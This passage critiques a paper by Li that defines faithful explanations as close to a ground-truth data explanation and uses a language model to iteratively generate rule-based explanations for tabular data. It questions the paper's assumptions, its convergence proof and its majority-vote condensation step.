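Here $F$ is the class of possible models, $R_{\text{set}}(F, \theta)$ is its Rashomon set, and $d$ measures the distance between two explanations. $E_S$ is the ground-truth explanation, which describes the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data. An explanation belongs to the set if it is close to $E_S$ and helps a model make nearly optimal predictions.

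Li calls explanations close to $E_S$ "faithful," meaning faithful to the data rather than to a model's reasoning. In one example from the paper, a known formula produces credit scores and gives slightly more weight to the use of available credit than to missed payments. One of the accurate models trained on these scores gives missed payments more weight, according to its Shapley values. If the model does weigh them this way, an explanation that reports this is faithful in the usual sense, but further from $E_S$ than one that describes the formula.

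The proposal also assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to nearly optimal predictions by accident. This assumption is weakest when many explanations compete, as they do when features are redundant. For example, if "highly" and "recommended" nearly always occur together and only "recommended" affects the outcome, an explanation based on "highly" is wrong but predicts the outcome almost as well as one based on "recommended".

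Li produces the set by using a language model to write rules that explain a table of data, make predictions from those rules, and revise the rules based on the mistakes. Varying the starting prompt and hiding a random 20 percent of the features in each round lead to different explanations. Li proves that this process can come arbitrarily close to every explanation in the set. But one assumption, that for each explanation some version of the process settles arbitrarily close to it, is nearly the same as the conclusion.

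The method predicted bank customers' departures, patients' survival and clicks on a video platform better than other approaches did. This supports the claim that good descriptions of the data improve predictions, but it doesn't show that the explanations reveal why a model made a given prediction. All the experiments used tables, not free text.

At the end, the method condenses the set into one explanation. It splits every explanation into claims and keeps only the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations. This removes odd claims that appear in a single run, but it can also remove good alternatives. Suppose a third of the explanations for the long film review mention the superb acting, a third the gorgeous score, and a third the wish to watch the film again. No reason has a majority, so the final explanation would omit all three.
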